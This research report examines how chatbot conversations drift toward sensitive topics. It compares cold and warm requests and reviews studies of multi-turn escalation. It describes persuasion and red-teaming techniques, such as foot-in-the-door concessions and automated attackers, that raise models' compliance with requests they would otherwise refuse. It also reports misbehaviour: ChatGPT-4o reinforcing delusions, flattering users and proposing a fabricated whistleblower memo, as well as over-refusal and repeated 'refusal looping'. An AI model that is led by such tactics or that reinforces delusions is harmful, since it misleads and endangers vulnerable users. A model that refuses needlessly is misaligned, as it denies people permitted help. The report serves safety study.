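# Gradual, unintended drift into sensitive topics in AI conversations

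## What drift is, and how it would be recognised

A conversation with an AI system drifts when it moves in small steps from an ordinary subject to a sensitive one without the user planning it. A student might start with homework, or a novelist with a plot, and some turns later reach material that developers train their systems to withhold or handle with care, such as weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm or the harassment of a particular person. Drift matters because the system may by then answer a question it would have declined if the user had opened with it.

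Deliberate escalation, a planned series of turns meant to obtain content the user expects the system to refuse, can look much like drift in a transcript. Most safety research on multi-turn conversations studies deliberate escalation by human or automated attackers, so applying its figures to ordinary users requires justification.

This report concerns conversations with chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece according to learned probabilities. They have been further trained to play the assistant in a conversation.

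### What the model reads, and what training teaches it

A chat model keeps no running memory between replies. Developers who build on Claude learn from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* that the interface is "stateless": they send the full history every time, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies together, with the new message at the end. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documents the same arrangement. (Anthropic now has a trial feature that stores the thread for a few minutes, which saves resending it. The earlier turns remain part of the conversation.)

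The trained model is the same at turn fifty as at turn one, so if its answers change, the cause is either the accumulated text or chance. The earlier "assistant" turns need not come from the model. A researcher can write a history, attach it to a request and observe the response, and much of the experimental work depends on this. The history may also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, says that in very long ChatGPT conversations the system cuts the text down and favours the newest and most relevant parts, possibly without the user's knowledge. A purpose that the user explained in turn two could be missing from the text by turn two hundred.

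In refusal training, developers write rules for what the model should decline, then train it so that replies that follow those rules become more likely. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should withhold detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities but may discuss the same subjects in general, factual terms. Trained models tend to follow such rules, but OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet do so fully.

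OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a training method called safe completions, which teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a high-level answer in place of risky detail. Because this allows responses between a plain yes and a plain no, a refusal in this report means a reply that declines to give what the user asked for, or the part of it that matters. Over-refusal means refusing a request that was safe to answer.

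Most tests in this area use single messages. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, notes that the standard collections of harmful requests, and those that probe for over-refusal, label each prompt without any preceding conversation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, observes that testers also usually send each prompt only once. Single prompts are practical because testers can give every model the same item. In a conversation, two models reply differently to the first message, so a second message written in advance may fit only one of them. But a score from single prompts is, in Jordan's phrase, "one point of a context-dependent function". OpenAI has said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, and *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety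 declined over successive turns with adversarial simulated users.

### Cold and warm requests

To find out what a conversation has done to an answer, one needs the answer the model would have given without it. A cold request is a request that arrives as the first and only message of a conversation. A warm request is the same request, word for word, after earlier turns. The difference between the two is the context effect:

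context effect = P(comply | history and request) − P(comply | request alone)

P(comply | …) is the probability that the model gives what the user asked for, given whatever comes after the bar. The effect is measured in percentage points. If a model complies with a request in 2 of 20 cold trials and 9 of 20 warm ones (invented figures), the estimated effect is 45% minus 10%, or +35 points. The effect is negative when the history makes the model more reluctant.

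Jordan uses this measure in an experiment on nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with scripted turns instead of live users. For each of 60 requests, he subtracts the cold rate from the warm rate, then averages the 60 differences. Every conversation in both conditions starts with the same system prompt, an instruction from the developer, so "alone" in the formula means without earlier turns. If the system prompt differed between conditions, it would be a second cause of any gap.

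A test for drift also needs a rule for partial answers. Jordan counts a trial as compliance only if two judge models, neither from the family under test, both label the reply as complying, so a partial answer counts as non-compliance. A model that slides from refusing to hinting would therefore show no effect, though it would under a looser rule.

### Three invented conversations

The first conversation begins with chemistry homework. A pupil asks for help balancing an equation, then asks why some reactions give off heat. The third question is about an industrial accident the teacher mentioned, the fourth is about the type of reaction behind it, and the fifth is about the exact conditions under which that reaction runs out of control. A model would answer each of the first four questions with or without the preceding conversation, so the context effect there is close to zero. The answers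 to the fifth could differ, because on its own it resembles a request for help in causing an accident, but after the other four it resembles more homework.

In the second example, a novelist describes a retired locksmith, then the man's debts, then the street outside a jeweller's shop. The fourth turn asks how he gets the door open, and the fifth asks for the method in enough detail that a reader could copy it. A cautious model might refuse the fourth request if it came without the earlier conversation but answer it in context, and few people would object, because the user plainly wants a scene. The story no longer explains the fifth request, since a novel doesn't need a burglary method that would work in real life.

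This conversation also shows a problem with the definition. If "how does he get the door open?" is sent alone, "he" refers to no one. Real messages depend on what came before, so a researcher who wants a cold twin has to add the missing context, and the result is not quite the message the user sent. Controlled experiments avoid this by using requests that make sense by themselves, but these are a somewhat unnatural sample of how people talk in a fifth turn.

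The third example is a complaint about a colleague. A woman describes a tiring week, then a man who takes credit for her work, then her theories about his character. In the fourth turn she says she wants him to be afraid of coming to the office, and in the fifth she asks when the office car park empties in the evening. That question would be trivial on its own, but a model might well decline to answer it after the earlier turns, in which case the context effect would be negative.

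The conversation may already have gone wrong at the third turn, though. OpenAI's rules include an example of a user who hates a coworker for typing slowly. The recommended reply sympathises, and the faulty one joins in the mockery. If a model sympathises at first but joins in the mockery by the third turn, the formula would not detect this change, because the user has not requested anything the model could refuse.

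Three things can change in a conversation: the user's subject, the model's standard for answering, and the model's character. The subject changes in all three conversations, and that change is the drift, which anyone can see in the transcript. The model's standard may change with it, but a model that refuses the pupil's fifth question as often as it would if it were the first question in the conversation has kept its standard. The model's character may also change, from an even-tempered assistant towards a fellow conspirator or the narrator of a crime. Researchers call this persona drift when they track it as movement of the model's internal state away from its trained assistant character. A model can lose its standard while keeping its usual character, or change character in a conversation that never comes near a sensitive subject.

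The context effect holds the wording of the request constant, so a change of subject alone cannot produce it. It shows that the answer changed, but not why. It may appear even when neither standard nor character has changed, because the same standard can give a different result when applied to more facts.

### Three readings of a changed answer

Suppose a model refuses a request made at the start of a conversation but answers the same request when it comes after earlier discussion. The discussion may have weakened a safeguard. It may instead have given the model context that justified answering, in which case the refusal was the worse reply. The two replies may also differ only by chance.

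AI developers expect their models to take context into account. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which common methods to look out for, even though a thief could use that answer too. The model should also refuse a user who states an illicit purpose, even if it would give another user the same information. Under Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's constitution, the model should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and treat users as relatively trusted adults. The constitution also treats needless refusal as a real downside.

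The same rules also limit how much context should count. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-ranking text, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles, so having answered earlier questions is no reason to answer the next one. Some content is off limits in any setting. For example, OpenAI doesn't allow a precise recipe for an illegal drug, even for informational or historical purposes. If the model provides such content later in a conversation, it has failed under OpenAI's own rules, and reviewers don't need to study the earlier messages to establish that.

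Chance is a serious alternative to both readings, because chat models normally sample their words and so can reply differently to identical input. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from two public collections to four small open models, each prompt 20 times under varied sampling settings and with no prior conversation. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far below the current frontier. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got at least two different labels out of refusal, partial answer and compliance. Replies to a minority of prompts varied a great deal, especially replies to requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether an answer does harm.

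Some of the inconsistency came from the grading. One model gave inconsistent responses to 32% of prompts according to one judge model and 27% according to another. Jordan's data suggest that current commercial models are also inconsistent, though less so. Excluding plainly harmful prompts, between 2% and 15% of the benchmark prompts that a model had refused once drew a mix of refusals and other replies over four new attempts, each made without any earlier conversation.

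Comparing one cold reply with one warm reply can suggest a context effect where none exists. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, whatever precedes it, then 16% of such pairs (0.8 × 0.2) will show a cold refusal and a warm answer. Selection makes the problem worse. A researcher who keeps only the requests refused on a first cold try, then tries each of them warm, will see compliance rise from zero to about 20% and may attribute the rise to the conversation. Jordan guarded against this by choosing his 60 requests from one set of cold replies, then measuring the cold rate again in the experiment itself.

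Repeated samples in both conditions are therefore the first evidence to ask for. Ten per condition are too few to settle much for a single request, because the standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points when the compliance rate is near one half. Averaging over many requests helps more. Jordan found that most of the variation in his effects was between requests, so adding new requests improved the precision of his estimate more than repeating the old ones would have.

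Once researchers have ruled out chance, they can distinguish failure from sound judgement by changing the conversation history and keeping the request the same. They can remove the turn in which the novelist explains the book. If the model still answers just as readily, the explanation was not the reason it answered. They can also put harmless turns of similar length on an unrelated subject before the request. If those turns raise compliance as much as the relevant ones did, it is hard to argue that the model was using the context.

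The content of the warm answer is also evidence. Jordan sorts requests by what a fully cooperative answer would provide, separating "operational" material, such as a procedure or script that could act on the world, from an opinion or explanation that exists only as prose. A method that opens the jeweller's door is operational, while a convincing scene set there is only prose. This judgement needs a reader who sees the whole sequence of turns. Jordan's judges saw only the final request and the reply, which is enough to count compliance but not to show whether complying was right.

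### Why the transcript does not settle intent

Drift and deliberate escalation differ in what the user planned, which the text doesn't show. A curious pupil and someone using homework as cover could write the same five chemistry turns, word for word. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) built 600 harmless conversations that escalate step by step towards a sensitive but safe question, so escalation alone doesn't prove an attack. An innocent opening doesn't prove that the user is harmless either, since a competent attacker would supply one.

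OpenAI instructs its model to assume best intentions when a user's intent is unclear and other rules permit an answer, and never to question users about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. This is a reasonable policy for replying, but it doesn't help a researcher determine how many of a million logged conversations drifted.

Evidence of intent has to come from outside the transcript. In an experiment, the researcher determines the intent by instructing a person or a simulated user (a language model that plays the human side) either to pursue a forbidden goal or to have no such goal. With real users, the evidence might come from a later interview or from the account's wider history. For example, the same request reworded across a dozen new conversations suggests a plan that no single conversation would reveal. Without such evidence, a transcript that moves from homework to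 a hazardous topic could reflect either deliberate steering or unintended drift.

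## Controlled experiments: the same request with and without earlier turns

An experiment can show whether earlier turns changed the answer, whatever the user intended. In August 2026, Jordan tested whether the door-in-the-face technique, which works on people, also works on chat models. Someone using this persuasion technique makes a large request, lets the other person refuse it, then makes a smaller one. In the original field experiment, from 1975, 50% of people agreed to the small request after refusing the large one, compared with 17% of those who heard only the small one.

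Jordan included a condition in which the earlier exchange was entirely ordinary, because a change that any earlier exchange would have produced is not evidence for the technique. Of everything in his experiment, this condition most closely resembles drift.

### Sixty opinion questions

Each of the 60 requests asks for a negative opinion about one kind of institution, with a single name as the answer, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. An answer might be unfair to a company, but it wouldn't give anyone instructions to follow. Models often decline anyway, mostly because they would be guessing. Two AI raters read one refusal of each request, given with no earlier turns. They agreed that 53 of the 60 refusals were based on a lack of knowledge, and there were none that both raters thought were based on the request being wrong in itself.

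Language models wrote the candidate questions, and Jordan kept those that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four cold tries. He then put each question to nine commercial models in four conditions:

- cold, with no earlier turns
- after a benign factual question about the same kind of institution, such as what services advertising agencies offer, which the model answered
- after a larger version of the same request, which told the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool
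- after the larger version of a different request, on an unrelated subject

The larger versions were included to draw refusals. In every warm condition, the model's own first reply stayed in the conversation, and one of the 60 questions followed with its wording unchanged. Each model answered each question ten times per condition, for a total of 600 conversations per model per condition. All user turns were scripted.

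To check the two judge models, a human reader labelled 100 replies blind. When the judges agreed with each other, the reader agreed with them 91% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the judges counted the reply as a refusal and the reader counted it as an answer.

Jordan ran the unrelated-refusal condition alongside a second set of cold trials. The two sets of cold rates differ by at most about two points on any model, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger effects below.

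### After one benign question

The table gives the share of trials in which each model complied, followed by the context effect in percentage points, in brackets. Anthropic makes Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Google makes the Gemini models.

| Model | Cold | After a benign question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% (−18.5) | 65.8% (+36.5) |
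| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% (−3.7) | 17.3% (+13.7) |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% (−6.2) | 32.3% (+25.8) |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% (−15.7) | 37.0% (+16.7) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% (−29.5) | 13.8% (−16.0) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% (−17.8) | 43.3% (−15.5) |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% (−34.5) | 51.2% (+5.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% (−24.0) | 1.7% (−23.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% (−10.5) | 12.0% (−2.2) |

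(A few differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

For Opus 5, 29.3% of 600 cold trials is 176 answers, and 10.8% of 600 warm trials is 65. The formula then gives:

context effect = 65/600 − 176/600 = 10.8% − 29.3% = −18.5 points

Averaging the 60 separate differences, as Jordan does, gives the same number, because every request had ten trials in each condition.

One benign question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points, and by 17.8 points when Jordan pooled them. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 had the smallest drops; they almost never answered these questions without an earlier turn, so their compliance could not fall much. The drop is statistically clear on the other seven models. It also doesn't depend on the strict rule for partial answers, since the estimates stay the same or grow by up to 3.5 points if one discards the trials on which the judges disagreed.

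This is the opposite of what someone worried about drift would expect, but it hardly makes the models safer. Jordan points out that, under published rules for chat models, they should not refuse to give opinions of this kind because of the topic. Many of these refusals are therefore arguably over-refusals, and the benign question produced more of them. This may be because a model that has just given a neutral, factual reply tends to continue in the same manner, which doesn't suit a guess about the worst advertising agency. The experiment can't confirm this. It has no condition with a benign question on an unrelated subject, so it can't show whether the shared subject mattered or whether any completed exchange would have had the same effect.

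The drop also did not appear with other requests. In a second experiment, Jordan tested six of the models on prompts from ten public benchmarks. For each model, he chose prompts it had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, leaving out the plainly harmful ones. Most refused prompts in these benchmarks ask for something the user could use, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Jordan describes the effect of the benign question here as "null to slightly positive". His published figures imply effects between about −3 and +5 points on the five models with at least 30 such prompts. He ran each prompt only once per condition, so these estimates are rough.

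The second experiment is probably the better guide to drift, because the worrying cases involve usable material rather than opinions about funeral providers. It gives no sign that asking one harmless question about a topic makes a model much more likely to give instructions on it. But it covers only borderline prompts and very short conversations, with just one earlier question.

Whether models answered a request depended far more on what it asked for than on the turns before it. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that a model had sometimes refused and had language models rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of the 265 on all four tries with no earlier turns, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. Some of the difference could come from paraphrase, because he had no control that changed the wording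 but still asked for usable content. Paraphrase seems unlikely to account for most of a gap that size, though. In the invented chemistry conversation, the pupil's move from asking why a reaction runs out of control to asking for the exact conditions may therefore matter more than the number of turns before it.

These experiments measure only refusals that the model itself writes. Some providers also run a separate filter that can stop a request before the model replies. When Jordan sent Opus 5 all 7,664 benchmark prompts with no earlier turns, the filter stopped 794 of them and the model refused another 790.

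### After an early refusal

Suppose the novelist's second message accidentally triggers a refusal, and the conversation continues. The refusal stays in the history and could make the model more cautious for the rest of the session.

In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had a language model act as an attacker against six 2024 models from Meta, Mistral and Cohere, in five-turn conversations across seven languages. The attacker obtained an unsafe reply in 54.7% of conversations. The target refused the opening message in 29% of conversations, and the attacker succeeded in only 6.6% of those. These figures imply a success rate of about 74% in the other conversations. Singhania and colleagues suggest that the refusal made later turns harder for the attacker because it stayed in the context.

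That may be partly right, but the researchers did not assign refusals at random. A blunt opening message is more likely to draw a refusal, and it may also make the attack less likely to succeed for other reasons. Openings from a public benchmark, which are mostly direct questions, drew refusals 49% of the time, compared with 12% for openings that people wrote for the study. The benchmark was already public when the developers trained their models, so some may have trained them to resist those prompts. Two sets of machine-written openings drew refusals at almost the same rate, around 27%, yet the attacker's final success rate differed by 13 points between them, so something about an opening besides the refusal it draws affects how the conversation ends.

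The counting method also widens the gap. An attack counts as successful if any reply is unsafe, including the first. By the study's definition, a refusal gives the user no information, so it can't count as unsafe, and a conversation that opens with one has four chances to produce an unsafe reply rather than five. In English, nearly a quarter of all conversations produced an unsafe reply at the first turn.

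Jordan's unrelated-refusal condition is better evidence, because he decided which questions came after a refusal. On the opinion questions, the unrelated refusal lowered compliance by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five models and made no clear difference on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Opus 4.5, perhaps because a modest question looks more reasonable after an extreme one. On the benchmark prompts, it lowered compliance by roughly 5 to 28 points on every model with enough prompts to support a conclusion.

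So an early refusal can cause later ones, though not on every model. The effect in these trials is much smaller than the gap in the attack study. For ordinary users this is mostly a drawback, because someone who triggers a mistaken refusal on one subject may get a worse answer on the next.

All nine models complied more with a request after a larger version of it had been refused than after an unrelated request, and the difference was clear on seven. Retreating to a smaller request in this way raised compliance on four Anthropic models compared with asking directly, but lowered it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro (see table). On the benchmark prompts, no model showed a clear gain. None of the 5,400 replies to a retreat in the main experiment mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there is no visible sign that the models that complied less had detected one.

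### After an earlier concession

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the study with the most conversations, uses a very different kind of earlier turn. It tested whether seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as authority and shared identity, make models more likely to explain how to make regulated substances. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, meaning that they work through the request before replying. The messages were scripted to obtain content that the models should withhold, so this report classes the attempts as deliberate, even those that take only a single message.

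The researchers ran a pilot to find substances that the models neither always refused to explain nor always explained, then chose six from different categories. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and one that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt, for a total of 126,000. A judge model scored each reply as a refusal, a partial answer that left out key details, or a full answer. Its scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

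Compliance averaged 35.3% without the principles and 51.3% with them. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, had found a rise from about 33% to 72% in GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning, partly with an easier request. The researchers now direct readers to the newer results.

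Most of that 16-point average isn't a context effect, because in the published examples six of the seven principles change only the wording of a single message. Only commitment, also known as the foot-in-the-door technique, adds an earlier turn, in which the user asks for something easier of the same kind and gets it before making the real request. The comparison is the real request on its own, so this is a cold and warm pair. Compliance was 47% cold and 83% warm, a context effect of +36 points. This was the largest rise of the seven, but Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general ranking because so much depended on how they worded each principle.

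Jordan reports that the effect of commitment varied widely between models. It raised the rate from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points on Haiku 4.5. The rate on Haiku 4.5 may have had little room to rise. If these figures and the published averages use the same measure, Haiku 4.5 must already have given at least a partial answer to about four-fifths of the cold requests.

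### Does the kind of earlier answer matter?

Both studies tested the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini. A benign factual question lowered its compliance by 34.5 points in Jordan's experiment, while an earlier answer to an easier request of the same kind raised it by 33.1 points in the other study. Compliance also fell in one study and rose in the other for Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5.

These results may be compatible if a benign answer in the history affects the model differently from a concession. A model that has listed the services of advertising agencies hasn't yet judged any of them, but if the history contains instructions for making one regulated substance, a request for another is for the same kind of content. Jordan explains his own results similarly, proposing that a model tends to continue the policy of its previous turn.

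His data contain a hint of this. Opus 5 sometimes supplied part or all of the ranking instead of refusing the larger request. It answered the smaller question 42% of the time after refusing outright, and 97% to 98% of the time after supplying at least part of the ranking. In the latter conversations, the model had actually made a concession of the same kind. But it may have done so on questions it was more willing to answer anyway, so the difference between the two groups can't show what effect the concession itself had.

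Neither study establishes this reading, because neither tested both kinds of history with the same requests. Jordan has no condition designed to produce an earlier concession, and Meincke and colleagues have no benign earlier turn, so some other earlier exchange might also have raised compliance in their study. The requests also differ, with one study asking for opinions and the other for procedures. Jordan's benchmark prompts are a better comparison for the procedures, and on those prompts GPT-5 mini complied about 5 points more often after a benign question. Using that figure instead of −34.5 reduces the difference between a benign answer and a concession from about 68 points to about 28, but the direction is the same.

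The earlier answers also had different sources. In Jordan's experiment they came from the model under test, while Meincke and colleagues, as Jordan describes their method, scripted the concession. A scripted concession shows how a model behaves after conceding, but not how often it would have conceded. Both matter in a real conversation, because a model that declines the easier request never has the concession in its history. Jordan also counts partial answers as non-compliance, while the commitment figures include them. GPT-5 mini graded the replies in the commitment study, including its own.

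The rise after a concession might have another explanation. The scripted answer adds relevant material to the conversation, so a model might give a fuller reply because it has more to work from, even if it is no more willing to answer. This matters especially where partial answers count, since the extra material could turn a vague reply into one specific enough to count.

Two other papers suggest that concessions build on one another, but neither isolates their effect experimentally. *SafeMT* (2025), which tests models that read both images and text, hypothesizes that cooperative early replies set a pattern that carries over to harmful requests. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* suggests something similar about conversations with a persistent attacker, but does not claim that the accumulated context is the only cause of the decline.

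### Several ordinary turns before a sensitive request

When the pupil in the chemistry example asks the fifth question, the conversation already contains four harmless answers, each a little more specific than the last. They might act like Jordan's factual warm-up, which barely changed compliance with requests for usable content, or like a series of very small concessions. Jordan's experiment can't show which is closer, because it covers only one earlier exchange, in English, mostly before a single type of question. Companies can also update eight of the nine models without notice while keeping the same names.

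No published experiment appears to lead a model through several ordinary turns to a sensitive request and then compare its answer with the one it gives to the same request without those turns. The nearest design is in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a set of three-turn conversations about images. In half of them, the first two questions are ordinary and the third has an unsafe version, which reveals an intention to cause harm when read with the earlier questions, and a safe version, in which the user's purpose stays innocent. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell the two versions apart, which requires it to use the whole conversation.

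That comparison keeps the history fixed and changes the final request, but measuring the effect of context requires the reverse. A model could do well on *MTMCS-Bench* by helping with every safe ending and declining every unsafe one, and still answer some unsafe question more readily after two ordinary turns than with no earlier turns.

Much of the material for the missing experiment already exists. The harmless escalating conversations in *TRACE* could supply the earlier turns. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) includes simulated users with a fixed, benign purpose who respond to a refusal by asking a related question, which would keep the conversation going without making the user adversarial. Each model would need to write its own replies throughout. A control conversation with the same number of turns on an unrelated subject would separate the effect of approaching the sensitive topic from the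 effect of a longer conversation.

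## Simulated conversations with users who are not attacking

Jordan's experiments include only one earlier exchange. Several research groups have studied conversations of ten or twenty exchanges by pairing the chatbot under test with a simulated user, a second language model that follows written instructions about a person's history, state of mind and needs. The two exchange messages until the conversation reaches a fixed length or the simulated user ends it. Judges, usually also language models, score the chatbot's replies against a list of faults.

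These simulated users want agreement, reassurance or affection and rarely ask for anything a chatbot would normally refuse, so the scores don't measure compliance in the way Jordan does. Instead, the judges rate how far the chatbot goes along with the user. These ratings capture changes that the context effect doesn't, such as the slide from sympathy to mockery in the complaint about a colleague.

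None of the simulated users in the four studies below tries to extract forbidden content. In three of the studies, though, the researchers told them to keep pushing, which ordinary people may not do.

### Scores that rise with the turns

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots treat people with mental-health problems. They defined 30 simulated people by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, and insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky or becoming close to the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all of them. Each simulated person had three conversations with each of nine chatbots released in 2024 and 2025, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The instructions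 for the simulated people ruled out direct requests for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so that any harm would come from the chatbot's own conduct.

A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 10 for "concerning behavior", a broad category of faults such as confirming a delusion or encouraging dependence. Ratings rose as the conversations went on, steeply with simulated mania and psychosis and more gradually with the other three vulnerabilities. Mania and psychosis also had the highest ratings overall, and OCD had the lowest.

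The researchers argue that chatbot habits which suit most users can worsen a particular illness. Enthusiasm for someone's plans is usually pleasant, but it may encourage a manic user who has stopped sleeping to stay up another night. The data only partly support this explanation. For OCD, the researchers describe a loop in which each reassuring answer brings relief and so prompts the next request. Yet OCD scored lowest of the vulnerabilities, and reassurance scored lowest of the aims. Simulated users with OCD drew higher scores mainly when their aim was dependence or help planning something risky. Either the chatbots handled requests for reassurance well, or the judge had trouble detecting the harm in reassurance.

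Weilnhammer and colleagues then grouped the conversations by the shape of their scores and found four patterns:

- low risk, where scores hardly moved
- gradual escalation, where they climbed over the conversation
- early escalation, where they rose after the first turn and stayed high
- recovery, where they rose and then fell

In their charts, the share of each pattern varies by vulnerability, aim and chatbot. The patterns are not sharply separated. The best grouping they tried scored 0.32 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1.

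In a follow-up analysis, 518 of the 720 conversations with eight of the chatbots (72%) continued after a reply that scored 7 or more. This happened in only 2 of 90 conversations with the ninth, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the individual replies, and the researchers found that models rate their own output about 0.9 points more leniently than other models rate it. But Sonnet 4.5 also had the lowest scores when Claude Opus 4.5 judged whole conversations, so leniency towards itself can't fully explain the difference.

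The simulated user could stop once it judged the test complete, and most conversations ended early. The rising curve might therefore partly reflect when the simulated user stopped. To check, the researchers continued 766 of these conversations to the tenth turn. The average conversation score rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of the conversations stayed in the same pattern.

A rise in scores could still mean either that the chatbot loosened its standard or that the simulated user said something harder to answer well. For example, a manic user might describe an idea in turn one and a plan to act on it in turn eight. The plan is harder to answer well, so a chatbot could do worse even if its standard hadn't changed. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so its ratings can't separate the two explanations. Sending the eighth message at the start of a new conversation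 would help separate them, but none of the four studies reports that comparison.

### A simulated user who follows the chatbot

When the simulated user pushes less, it is easier to attribute a change to the chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) came closest to using a simulated user who doesn't push. The open model Kimi K2 played a trusting "seeker" who enjoys ideas and theories. The researchers told it to follow if the chatbot led it into delusional thinking, but not to be the main instigator.

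They used 14 opening messages and ran each for 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They tested both models on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use, which made 56 conversations in total. On the website, research assistants pasted in each message by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

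| Behaviour | 4o, API | 4o, website | 5, API | 5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy (flattery) | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

On the website, ChatGPT-5 scored less than a third as high as ChatGPT-4o for harmful behaviours. This difference is large enough to be convincing even with 14 conversations per version. ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user more than it pushed back.

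ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, and almost never referred the user to help when accessed through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the harmful behaviour scores differed by only 0.31 points between the two, well within the margin of error. Kirgis and colleagues list several possible causes of the differences, including extra instructions and filters on the website. OpenAI has also said that it might route sensitive ChatGPT-4o conversations to another model, so another model may have written some of the "4o" replies on the website. The clinical audit tested all nine of its chatbots through an API, so its scores may not match what people see in the apps.

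The date of a test can matter as much. When another benchmark used the same openings in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. In October, under the same model name, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour.

The changes within conversations are the most relevant to drift. On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree for the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. ChatGPT-4o's referrals to help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's kept increasing until near the end. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o spent the first five turns calming the user and recommending professional help, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. A five-turn test would have missed that rapid escalation.

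In another conversation, the simulated user began with suspicions about vaccines. The discussion moved on to cold storage, then to tracking labels and barcodes. ChatGPT-4o told the user that they were not imagining a conspiracy, and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials, "just as a thought experiment". Some turns later, once the memo was written, ChatGPT-4o praised it for reading like a real leak and suggested adding a fake internal response that denied everything. Calling the memo fiction made each step look small, but the resulting document could pass for evidence.

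The chatbot made the suggestions, which fits the simulated user's instructions not to lead. The researchers had also told the simulated user to turn down code and other "artifacts" and say it just wanted to talk, so their instructions are very unlikely to have caused the memo. This is good evidence that ChatGPT-4o could take a willing user further than the user had asked to go.

It is weaker evidence about drift from an ordinary subject, because 10 of the 14 openings already concern conspiracies or come from someone in a state resembling mania or psychosis. The other four are closer to everyday curiosity, such as a question about the brain's magnetic fields. On the openings about open-ended intellectual exploration, ChatGPT-5 behaved much more like ChatGPT-4o. Its improvement may therefore be smallest when a conversation starts innocently, but there were too few of these conversations to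 establish that.

### What happens after pushback

A chatbot that resists can still handle the conversation badly. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied users who justify doing something wrong. They took 298 dialogues from an existing collection and used a language model to profile the user in each, including their emotional vocabulary, sense of responsibility and attitude to the assistant. A simulated user with that profile then went through five stages. It introduced a morally awkward situation, distanced itself from responsibility, grew angry, challenged the assistant directly and finally refused to reconsider. The chatbots were GPT-4o and four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all now old.

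One recurring failure was "refusal looping". In an example from Deng and colleagues, a user defends stealing from a shop because the shop has insurance. The assistant says that it can't encourage illegal behaviour, and when the user argues that nobody gets hurt, it repeats the sentence word for word. The user becomes more heated while the assistant adds nothing. The researchers call such a dialogue "safe yet unusable", and they connect this rigidity with low scores in conversations about serious crimes. On a scale of 1 to 10 that combines tone, ethical guidance, empathy and engagement, Llama 3 8B averaged 7.0 overall but 5.8 in those conversations.

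The design can't show whether the repeated refusals made the user angrier, because each stage began at a fixed point in the conversation, whatever the chatbot had said. The simulated user read the replies and could respond to their content, but it would have moved on to anger after a good reply too. The example does show that repeating the same refusal gives the user no new reason to stop and doesn't help with whatever prompted the request.

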